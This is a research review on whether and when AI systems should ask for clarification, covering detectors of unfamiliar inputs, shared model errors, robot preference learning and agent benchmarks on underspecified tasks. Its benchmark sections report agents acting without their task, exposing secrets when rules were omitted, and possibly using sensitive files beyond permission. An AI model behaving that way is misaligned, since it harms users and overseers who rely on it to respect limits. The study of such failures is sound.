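A system could avoid the need for good rival hypotheses by asking whenever an input looks unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues' guarantees rely on something like this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual detectors can't reliably recognize unfamiliar inputs, because they use a classifier that learned only to separate familiar classes.

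Some detectors flag an input when the classifier has low confidence in its label. But confidence can be low for a blurred picture of a cat, even though cats are familiar, and a classifier for cats and dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence. Other detectors flag an input when its internal features are far from those of the training data. These fail when the classifier never learned the feature that sets the new input apart. In one test, researchers showed dogs to a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Its features for dogs largely overlapped with those for cats. The detector scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that it ranks every dog image as less familiar than every image from the training classes.

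The researchers tested how much a better detector could achieve by training one on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures, which a real system wouldn't have. Even this detector made many errors on difficult sets, because the classifier's features lacked the information needed to tell the two kinds apart. Larger networks, more data and ensembles didn't remove the problem.

Even a detector that used learned features could miss Soares's doll, because a network trained only to tell happy people from suffering ones would not need to learn what separates a person from an imitation. This is a problem for the distance-based version of the rule that a system should ask whenever its hypotheses disagree.

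### Blind spots that language models share

Language models learn far more features than a classifier of cats and trucks, but they also tend to be wrong about the same things. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same true and false claims. They measured *false agreement*, the share of false claims that both models in a pair accept. If the models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

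false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose two models each accept 25% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Then 13% of false claims will be accepted by both models, about twice as many as if their errors were independent. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this share to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's error rate to 20% reduces it to 9.8%.

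This helps to explain why choosing models from different families did little to reduce false agreement. When the researchers used one type of classifier to read the models' judgements from their internal states, choosing different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

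Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to catch some shared errors without an overseer. They asked each model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written answers. It can't catch a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent. A trained detector found shared errors fairly well on familiar datasets, scoring 0.82 on the same scale as before, but it scored only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A search for unknown ambiguities would need the detector to work on new datasets.

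Other studies also found that different companies' models have similar weaknesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found higher agreement on wrong answers between models of similar size and between models from the same developer.

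These errors are about facts, so they are only indirect evidence about ambiguities. But they add to the doubts about having a system ask for clarification when several models disagree, and they are a problem for developers who hope that training one capable model to ask will be enough.

### Weeks of questions about the wind

A system that represents the difference between a person and a doll also represents many other differences, and it may ask about irrelevant ones first. Soares imagines a value learner that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation. Its programmers lose interest long before it asks whether brains are necessary.

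If the system's examples don't settle whether happiness counts for less on a windy day, the system is right to treat that as an ambiguity, just like whether brains matter. Suppose the data leave 1,000 features undecided, including brains, and the system assigns each the same probability of mattering. It would have no reason to ask about one before another, so on average it would ask about 500 others before it got to brains. At 20 questions a day, that would take 25 days.

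Choosing questions by how much they reduce uncertainty doesn't help a system find the differences that matter, because a yes or no about wind can provide as much information as one about brains. This is a serious problem for the view that a system should ask whenever its hypotheses disagree. Under the value-of-information rule, the system would ask about brains first if it expected a mistake about brains to be a million times worse than one about wind. But the rule doesn't supply that estimate, which has to come from what the system already believes about people.

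### Why volume and distance do not measure importance

Some proposals look for a general rule that would make a system cautious without anyone having to list what matters. Alex Turner's *Ambiguity Detection*, a blog post on classifiers that can say "I don't know", uses volume. An ordinary classifier for cats and dogs divides the whole input space between them, so every possible picture counts as one or the other, however strange it is. Turner wants the classifier to claim as little of the space as it can and leave the rest as "unknown". Training would minimise

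*L*(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λ₁*R* + λ₂*V̂*

where *L* penalises wrong labels, *R* penalises complicated rules, and *V̂* grows with the share of the input space that the classifier assigns to any class other than "unknown". The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Without *R*, the classifier could draw a tiny region around each training picture. With it, the classifier should find a compact, simple region that contains the cats, and widen that region when new cats fall outside it.

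The volume is hard to calculate. A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels is made up of 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are about 10 to the power 473,479 possible pictures. No computer can check them all, and a random sample would be almost entirely coloured noise. Turner notes that such a sample would reveal little except whether a class extends indefinitely in some direction.

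Even a perfect measurement of volume wouldn't show which differences matter. If "has a brain" and "is on a hill" are both yes/no features, each divides the input space in half. A volume penalty would then give the system as much reason to restrict happiness to things on hills as to things with brains.

Distance has the same defect, as the tank pictures show. Brightening a whole picture by 10 levels out of 255, as a change in weather might, changes all 196,608 numbers and moves the picture about 4,430 units in a straight line through the input space. Adding a small tank that covers 20 × 20 pixels and changes each number there by 50 levels moves it about 1,730 units, so by this measure the change in weather is more than twice as large as the addition of the tank.

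Adding more features makes the problem worse. With 10,000 independent yes/no features, two random cases usually differ on about 5,000 of them, give or take 50. A doll that matched a person in everything except having a brain would differ from that person on only one. Li and colleagues found a similar problem in their detectors of unfamiliar pictures. Keeping only the most useful directions in the network's features improved the detectors' scores by more than 10 points out of 100 on average, but the directions that worked best for one set of unfamiliar pictures made detection worse on others.

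In the comments on Turner's post, one reader suggested working with the much smaller set of features that a neural network extracts from a picture. If the shaggiest training picture is a dog, a system could generate a far shaggier picture and pay someone to say what it shows. If they say it is a dog, the system doubles the shagginess, and if not, it halves it, until it finds the point where the person stops seeing a dog. This is close to the idea behind ReQueST, and it would need very few questions to find a boundary. But it can only explore features that the network has. Turner's post raises the same concern, since relying on learned features assumes that they represent unseen inputs as well as seen ones.

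### What could tell a system which differences matter

Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, and cites work by the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues. A child who hears three different horses called "horse" doesn't conclude that the word means "animal". If it did, and one animal in ten were a horse, the chance that three random examples would all be horses would be 1 in 1,000. The child also doesn't consider "every horse except Clydesdales" very likely, because people seldom have a word for such a category. "Horse" is therefore the best explanation of the three examples.

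A system that reasoned like this would ask far fewer pointless questions, which would help every approach that relies on a list of hypotheses. The weak point is the assumption that the examples are a random sample. Soares's training data leaves out dolls by oversight, but a learner can't tell that from the examples alone.

Soares also notes that a system's model of people, if good enough, might already include the fact that they care more about brains than about breezes. He writes that the difficulty would be designing the system to use that knowledge in exactly the right way. Language models now provide much of the knowledge, but they are less reliable when people disagree. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) warn in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that a model may settle on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, such as "hate speech" or "qualified". A system that relies on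 such a model to choose questions may then never ask about the other meanings.

A third possibility is to ask people for explanations instead of labels. If any of 1,000 features could be the one that matters, a yes or no provides at most one bit of information, while "because it has no brain" identifies the feature and provides about ten. People can also name a feature that the system lacks, as the engineers can in He and Dragan's method. So of these remedies, only explanations directly address missing features as well as irrelevant ones, provided that the system can learn what the new word refers to.

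### A robot that works out what its teacher neglected

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents ASQ, a method for robots that learn from demonstrations. ASQ combines a statistical test with a language model's knowledge of what people care about. For example, someone guides a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. They concentrate on keeping the cup upright, so the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care how close the arm gets to the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

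The model of the demonstrator shows why. The probability that a person demonstrates a path ξ is

*P*(ξ) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(ξ))

where φᵢ is the path's score on feature *i*, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is 0, the value of θᵢ makes no difference to the demonstrations, so they contain no evidence about it.

ASQ looks for neglected features in four steps:

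1. It measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People usually keep a feature steady if they are attending to it.
2. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, one for demonstrators who attend to the feature and one for those who don't. These come from simulated demonstrators who attend to every possible combination of features.
3. It asks GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task, and drops the others.
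4. It calculates which set of neglected features best explains the variances.

For example, suppose the spread in distances from the laptop is nine times as likely if the person wasn't attending to the laptop as if they were. A robot that initially considered both possibilities equally likely would then be 90% sure the person wasn't. It would say, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to laptop," and ask for more demonstrations focused on it. It would then give the new demonstrations more weight as evidence about the laptop and less as evidence about everything else.

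In simulation, the robot received ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more. ASQ recovered the person's preferences faster than asking about random features did, and came close to a version that was told which features the person had neglected. Its advantage was small when the neglected feature was height above the table, because attending to the other three already produced good paths. The researchers then added four objects that nobody cared about: an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker. With GPT-5.2 filtering these out, ASQ did at least as well as the random methods in every test.

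Twelve people then taught a real robot arm in three ways. The table shows how three new demonstrations changed the quality of the paths the robot chose, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Before asking for demonstrations, the robot | Average change |
|---|---|
| gave no guidance | −0.018 |
| showed the path it would take | −0.016 |
| named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

The difference is statistically significant but small, and it depends on the weighting. When the researchers gave all the demonstrations equal weight, naming the feature changed the score by −0.017, much like the other two methods. When they used the special weighting for all three methods, the differences were no longer significant. So the question helped mainly because it told the robot what the new demonstrations were about. Participants did not report significantly less effort when the robot named a feature. Five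 preferred this method, five preferred seeing the robot's path and two preferred no guidance. The researchers ensured that the robot always named the right feature, so the study did not test whether it could find that feature itself.

According to an appendix to *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the question was itself ambiguous. Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer to the laptop than before. Others kept as far away as possible. The standard deviation of participants' average scores for this feature rose from 0.062 without guidance to 0.137 with it. For the task about distance from a person, it rose from 0.022 to 0.099.

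Merker and colleagues reduce this problem in *Asking Smarter Questions*, where a robot shows two paths that differ mainly in a feature the person neglected when teaching the robot, and asks which is better. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, starts over on the neglected ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no weight. In simulation, this improved the results by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active learning. But if the robot wrongly decides that the person neglected a feature, it discards good evidence and does worse at first. Telling people to focus on one feature can also backfire after several questions, because the robot can no longer learn from their answers how to balance that feature against the others.

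This work gives some support to the view that a system should ask when it is uncertain what people want, since it separates indifference from inattention, which standard methods confuse. It also supports constructing test cases, as long as something else has identified the right feature to vary. But the variance test would do badly on Soares's example. Happy people live at every elevation and in all kinds of weather, and all of them have brains. The robot would therefore ask about wind and elevation. It would treat brains as settled, because it can't distinguish a feature that a teacher carefully controlled from one that never had a chance to vary.

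Only the language model would filter out questions about the weather. This is evidence for Christiano's view, although four objects on a table are an easy test. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to reject any feature whose importance was unclear, which spares the overseer questions about forks. But a feature that matters in a way nobody expected would probably look unclear too, and the robot would never ask about it.

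## When AI agents fail to ask, have they missed the ambiguity or ignored it?

When a language-model agent doesn't ask about an unclear request, it may have missed the ambiguity, in which case it needs a better way of finding ambiguities. Or it may have noticed the ambiguity and carried on, in which case Christiano was right that the problem is motivation, and training or clearer instructions could fix it.

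Several studies from 2026 measured what agents do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all their proprietary models named below, and DeepSeek V3.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and the Qwen models have newer versions. Patterns that recur across generations of models are therefore more informative than any single rate.

### Deep research agents

Deep research agents search the web and scientific papers, then write long reports with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied what people leave out of their questions to these agents by following three junior researchers who used one for two weeks. Whenever an answer disappointed them, the researchers rewrote the question and asked again. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. The missing information included a limit on scope in 45% of these cases,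 a precise term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from questions in three existing benchmarks. They tested DR Tulu-8B and Tongyi DeepResearch, two fairly small models trained for this work, and GPT-5.4 with the same search tools as DR Tulu. Nobody told the agents that a question might be incomplete. A language model sorted the responses into three types, using each agent's recorded reasoning as well as its answer, and its labels closely matched those of human readers on a sample. These are the results on two of the benchmarks when all the applicable details were missing:

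| Agent | Benchmark | Asked | Stated an assumption | Showed no recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | ResearchQA | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | DeepResearch Bench | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DR Tulu-8B | ResearchQA | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B | DeepResearch Bench | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | ResearchQA | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | DeepResearch Bench | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

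On this evidence, agents more often miss the ambiguity than notice it and fail to ask, but they also differed in what they did after noticing it. On ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 asked in about 70% of the runs in which it showed any recognition of the ambiguity, while DR Tulu asked in under 2%. GPT-5.4 was much less likely to ask when only one kind of detail was missing. On ResearchQA, it never asked about a missing preference and asked about a missing scope in only 1.7% of runs.

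With the details missing, the answers' scores against the original questions fell by 60% to 65% on ResearchQA. Scores also fell on the other two benchmarks, where the researchers checked the citations of DR Tulu and GPT-5.4, but the citations supported the agents' claims about as well as before. One ResearchQA question was about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsillectomy, DR Tulu mostly answered a different question, about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

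The table probably overstates how often the agents missed something, because some of the shortened questions are fine as they are. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a drug for eczema, DR Tulu's answer still got full marks. An agent that answers such a question without comment has not obviously failed.

### Recognising a gap and acting anyway

A model may also detect a gap without writing anything about it, as *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) notes about its own logs. The agents in those logs needed a number that was no longer in their context. Some continued without comment, while Claude Opus 4.6 stated that the number was missing and then continued with an invalid substitute.

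In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tried to separate recognising ambiguity from acting on it by giving models the same 1,000 trivia questions twice, once to answer and once to judge for ambiguity. Most models correctly identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when judging, but none asked for clarification on more than about 5% when answering. All ten models are now old. Six are from OpenAI, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, and the others are Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

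The gap between detecting ambiguity and asking about it is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Most of the models also labelled many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct judgements came from a general tendency to use that label. Asking a model whether a question is ambiguous also hints that it might be, which a real user wouldn't do.

A harsher test makes the missing information obvious. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) stopped agents partway through tasks and replaced the task description with "xxxx". They kept the history and current situation, and told the agents they could ask a question. GPT-5.6 Sol still acted in 81% of its responses in simulated household chores, 95% in online shopping and 37% in science experiments. The rates for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.5-Plus, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B ranged from 42% to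 99%. In some responses, the agent acknowledged that the task was missing but went ahead anyway.

The most important factor was whether the situation suggested a next step. An agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf can easily predict that it should put the book there. In household situations with such a cue, GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time, compared with 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a place.

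This points to a third explanation, habit. An agent trained on recorded tasks can often predict the next action from the situation alone, so it can learn to rely less on the request. Liu and colleagues trained seven models on such recordings and found that the models' attention to the task description generally fell during training. They also trained one model to restate its task before acting. In one case, it correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Better detection of ambiguity would not have helped, because the model had already stated the right goal.

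### Which gaps prompt a question

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks for *AM-BENCH*, such as setting permissions on a shared folder or reporting on a website's access logs, to compare different kinds of gap in the instructions. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. In one task, the complete version asks for an exact line count, the version with an ambiguous goal asks for a "suitable summary", and the version with a missing goal names the file but not what to do with it.

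The researchers tested five models: DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3. They ran each model in four *harnesses*, the software that assembles what a model sees and runs its tools. They repeated every combination three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the original task and followed all its rules, including any the researchers had removed from the request.

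| Version of the task | Agent asked | Finished | Followed the rules | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | – | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 13.2% | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 31.8% | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 11.7% | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 15.6% | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 5.8% | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
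| Constraints missing | 4.9% | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Agents asked for clarification most often when they could not proceed and least often when they could proceed but should not have. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished slightly more tasks than with complete instructions, but they broke the rules in nearly every run. In 141 such runs using GLM-5.3 with the Codex harness, the agent exposed secrets or internal data 95% of the time, compared with under 1% when the instructions were complete.

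The agents sometimes had little to notice, so it would be unfair to blame every failure to ask on carelessness. Huang and colleagues also changed the descriptions of tools and files. In one task, the complete version marked two items as private or secret, while the version with ambiguous constraints described them as useful for validation.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* argues that an ambiguity is easier to notice than a missing fact. In AM-Bench, however, agents asked more than twice as often when the goal was missing as when it was ambiguous. An agent can pick one reading of a vague goal and start work, but it can't start without a goal. The argument fits constraints better, because an agent that hasn't been told about a rule can finish the job without it.

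Nobody answered the agents' questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated what answers would have achieved. If *J* is a run's actual success, *C* is 1 when the agent asked and 0 when it didn't, and *F* is the same system's average success on the complete task, then

estimated success = (1 − *C*)*J* + *CF*

If the user supplied everything that was missing whenever the agent asked, and the agent then did as well as if it had known from the start, average success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing. When the constraints were missing, it would rise only from 0% to 3.2%, because the agent asked in just 4.9% of those runs.

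### The same model can ask often or rarely

In AM-Bench, changing the harness, the software around a model, made a large difference to how often the model asked for clarification. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its incomplete tasks with the NullClaw harness and 3.0% with OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often with OpenClaw (19.4%) than with NullClaw (10.5%). This suggests that failing to detect gaps isn't the only reason agents don't ask. But a harness affects what a model sees as well as how readily it asks, so the comparison doesn't isolate willingness.

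Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, come closer to doing so. LHAW is a method for making incomplete versions of long tasks, which works in three stages:

1. A language model divides a complete request into pieces of information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context. It scores how critical each piece is and how easily an agent could guess it, then gives priority to pieces with a high value of criticality × (1 − guessability).
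2. The system deletes one or two pieces.
3. Agents attempt the shortened task several times. If they always fail, the missing information is *outcome-critical*. If their results vary, it is *divergent*, and if they reliably succeed, it is *benign*.

The last stage also removes requests that have become valid new tasks. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", which needs no clarification. The deep research study had no such filter.

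The final collection has 285 incomplete tasks. Each model had a tool for putting questions to a simulated user, who knew the missing information. The table shows how often each model used it:

| Model | Using online tools (MCP-Atlas) | Office work (TheAgentCompany) | Repairing code (SWE-Bench Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
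| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

The simulated user's answers helped most in tasks with online tools. When given all the information, the models solved 87% to 100% of these tasks in at least one of three attempts. They solved 39% to 47% when information was missing and they had nobody to ask, and 65% to 78% when they could ask the simulated user. In office work, the same help added only 4 to 7 percentage points. Asking more was not always efficient. A language model that reviewed the runs found unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked anything.

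Pu and colleagues then reran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the online tasks, changing only a note about the user. When the note described a supervisor sitting with the agent, waiting to help, the model asked 266 questions in 300 runs. When it described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, the model asked 124. The answers raised average progress on the tasks by 25.6 percentage points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. The tasks had the same gaps in both cases, so the model could have asked many of the questions missing from the executive's runs. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that willingness to ask matters.

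The model was also somewhat selective about when it asked. It asked 0.99 questions per run when the missing information was outcome-critical and the user was the supervisor, but only 0.22 when the missing information was benign and the user was the executive.

Even on the same benchmark, the same models can ask at very different rates. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each of underspecified office tasks from TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The LHAW figures for those models are 87%, 79% and 32%. *Ask Early* used fewer of the underlying tasks and a different set-up, so neither set of figures should be treated as a fixed trait of the models.

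### When an answer is still useful

Gulati and colleagues mainly wanted to know how the value of an answer changes as a task proceeds. In one of their examples, an agent spends 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before it discovers that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. They express the idea as a bound:

value of an answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

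Here *C*(*t*) ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how much the agent's actions so far depend on the missing information. If three quarters of the work depends on a guess, the answer is worth at most a quarter of what it was at the start.

To test this, they disabled the agents' ability to ask and supplied the missing information themselves at set points, measured against the number of actions a fully informed agent needed. They used 84 of the LHAW tasks and the three models above, plus DeepSeek V3.2 on the online tasks. These are some of the success rates, again counting the best of three attempts:

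| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, online tools | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, online tools | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, code repair | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Constraint, code repair | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

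In tasks that use online tools, information about the goal helps an agent a lot at the start but little by a third of the way through. Late answers also waste work. In the office tasks, as the answer came later, the share of actions taken before the answer that a fully informed agent would not have taken rose from 0% to 22%.

The data don't fully support the abstract's claim that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. In code repair, learning the goal at 90% still raised success from 46% to 71%. A fully informed agent needed only one action for some of those repairs, so all five answer times coincided, which flattens the curve. The steep drop in success with online tools is based on only 18 task-model combinations, of which 14 succeeded with the answer at 10% and 9 with the answer at 30%.

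In the 300 sessions where models could ask freely, GPT-5.2 first asked 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that this is much too late for questions about goals. But those sessions were office work, where learning the goal made no reliable difference at any point. Agents succeeded 11% of the time when they learned it early and 12% when they never did. Checking the goal first is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from other tasks.

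### Asking in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers real users of its coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic doesn't state the rates in its text, but the software company Cosmic reports in a blog post that on the most complex tasks Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%.

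When Claude Code stopped itself, it did so to clarify a vague or incomplete request 13% of the time. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering test results or diagnostic information (21%). It also stopped to request passwords or access (12%) and to seek approval (11%).

This is better evidence than a benchmark that agents ask in practice, but it doesn't show whether they ask at the right times. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the rate. Claude also classified the sessions itself. There is no count of the times it should have asked but didn't, although people's reasons for interrupting it give a hint. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, some of which Claude might have obtained earlier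 by asking.

### When an agent should state an assumption and proceed

An agent that doesn't ask may still be addressing the ambiguity, either by stating its assumption and continuing or by covering several readings at once. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang et al., 2026) gives the example of a parent who wants to limit a child's use of a tablet. A Claude model asks which device it is, while a GPT model gives instructions for several devices. Some parents would prefer the GPT model's reply.

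Song and colleagues compared 18 models on 86 everyday tasks:

- **OpenAI:** GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, and GPT-OSS 120B
- **Anthropic:** Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5
- **Google:** Gemini 3.7 Flash and three sizes of Gemma 4
- **Qwen:** Qwen 3.7 Max, Plus and Flash
- **Others:** DeepSeek V4 Flash, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, Muse Spark 1.3 and Solar Pro 4

The GPT and Claude models, except the smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions, while the Qwen and Google models more often filled in missing information without saying so. If a travel plan assumes a car but doesn't mention it, a traveller who relies on public transport might book a hotel before finding out.

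People often proceed on a guess too. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examined conversations in which one person tells another what to build. The builders rarely asked about ambiguous phrases and usually acted on their best guess, although this sometimes wasted moves. Language models in the same situations sometimes did ask.

The case for proceeding depends on how cheaply the user can correct a mistake. In the earlier calculation, acting on the wrong reading left the user 60 worse off than acting on the right one, and a question cost 1, so the system needed to be 98.3% sure before acting without asking. Suppose instead that the agent states its assumption, the user always notices a wrong one, and putting it right costs 3. The agent then needs to be only 67% sure. If the user overlooks one wrong assumption in ten, the threshold rises to about 89%. (Users who approve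 things without reading them would push it back towards 98.3%.)

Mistakes are often easy to undo. Anthropic estimates that irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, make up only 0.8% of its agents' actions through its public API. But a task can involve many actions, and if irreversible ones were spread evenly, a task with 50 actions would have a 33% chance of including at least one. An agent could therefore state an assumption and work from it for most of a task, but still need to ask before one step.

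*Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes two situations in which an agent should ask. The first is when the agent lacks information it needs to act. If a user says "give Sarah a bonus", the agent needs to know which Sarah, how much and why. The second is when the next step makes a real commitment or has a large effect and the user hasn't clearly approved that exact step.

There is less evidence that stating an assumption improves the result. In three of the four conditions that Wen and colleagues compared, answers lost more quality when the agent stated an assumption than when it showed no sign of noticing a gap. They suggest that the agents may have noticed mainly the more serious gaps, which would make stated assumptions look harmful even if they aren't. A stated assumption helps only if the user reads it and replies.

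### Gaps that nobody planted

AM-Bench and LHAW both start from a request that their designers treat as complete. This lets the designers check whether an agent asks about the right thing, but they can test only for information somebody had already thought to write down. Soares's smiling doll would never appear in such a test, because the original instructions didn't mention dolls, so there would be nothing to delete.

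LHAW's scoring can even penalize an agent for asking about a real gap in the original task. Its simulated user answers only questions about the deleted information and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement. The agent therefore learns nothing by asking about other gaps, and the reviewing model might count the question as unnecessary. LHAW also relies on each benchmark's existing checks to decide which gaps matter. If agents all made the same harmful assumption and the checks didn't measure the harm, LHAW would classify the gap as benign.

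Some gaps appear only after the agent has started work. *GapLeak* (2026) considers an agent filling in a web form that requires a detail the user never supplied. The agent may be able to find it in more sensitive files that it can access but has no permission to use for this task. Once it submits the form, it can't take the information back. A person might skip the field or give up on the form. Deleting words from requests would not reproduce this problem, because nothing was wrong with the user's request.

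These tests also don't show what share of an agent's questions would be useful in ordinary work, because most of their tasks contain a gap. Suppose an agent asks about 32% of requests that have a gap and 5% of those that don't. If half of all requests have a gap, 86% of the agent's questions are about real gaps. If only one request in twenty has a gap, 25% of its questions are, and users may start to ignore them.

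The closest evidence on natural gaps comes from the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study, who rewrote their questions, and from Claude Code users, who interrupted to add missing context. Both groups had noticed that something was wrong. If a researcher had accepted a report without realising that it answered a different question, they would not have rewritten the question, and the study would not have recorded the gap.

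## Can the questions and answers be trusted?

When an agent notices a gap and asks about it, the reply may still mislead it. The earlier calculation of what a question is worth assumed that the overseer always answers correctly. Suppose instead that the overseer is right with probability *r*. With the same stakes (10 for acting on the right reading, −50 for the wrong one, and a cost of 1 for the question), asking and then following the answer is worth

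10*r* − 50(1 − *r*) − 1 = 60*r* − 51

Acting immediately on an interpretation with probability *p* is worth 60*p* − 50, so asking is better only if the overseer's accuracy, *r*, exceeds *p* by more than 1/60. If the overseer is right 86% of the time, a system should ask when it is 80% confident but not when it is 90% confident.

### Overseers without a settled answer

An overseer may not understand a case at all, as with the random pixels in Arbital's version of the tank example. ReQueST reduces this problem by favouring realistic cases, although this yields somewhat less information. People may also have no firm view of a realistic case.

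Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people give the same answer when a moral question is repeated. They asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Over up to ten sessions in two weeks, six pairs of patients reappeared with their details in a different order. In the larger of two studies, with 82 participants, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time for the three easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time for the three hard ones. A window asked them to confirm each choice, but they went back less than 2% of the time, so asking "are you sure?" would prevent few of these inconsistencies.

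Inconsistent answers to hard questions are a problem for systems that ask only when their hypotheses disagree, because these systems skip many easy cases and probably send the overseer more of the hard ones. The KWIK enumeration algorithm, for example, would delete the true rule after a single answer that contradicted it. Someone who gives their usual answer to hard questions 86% of the time has only a 5% chance of giving it on 20 in a row.

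Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated people to test whether choosing questions carefully still helps when answers are inconsistent or preferences change. It helped when the inconsistency was small, or when people wavered mainly between options they valued almost equally. It could do no better than random choice, or even worse, when preferences depended on many features and changed drastically partway through, because the system was choosing questions based on answers that no longer applied.

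The advantage also disappeared when people decided in ways very different from any the system could represent. Suppose someone holds heavy drinking against a patient only if the patient has no children. A system that gives each feature a fixed weight can't learn this, however well it chooses its pairs. The person could state the exception in one sentence, so asking for reasons along with answers would help if the system can add the exception to its hypotheses.

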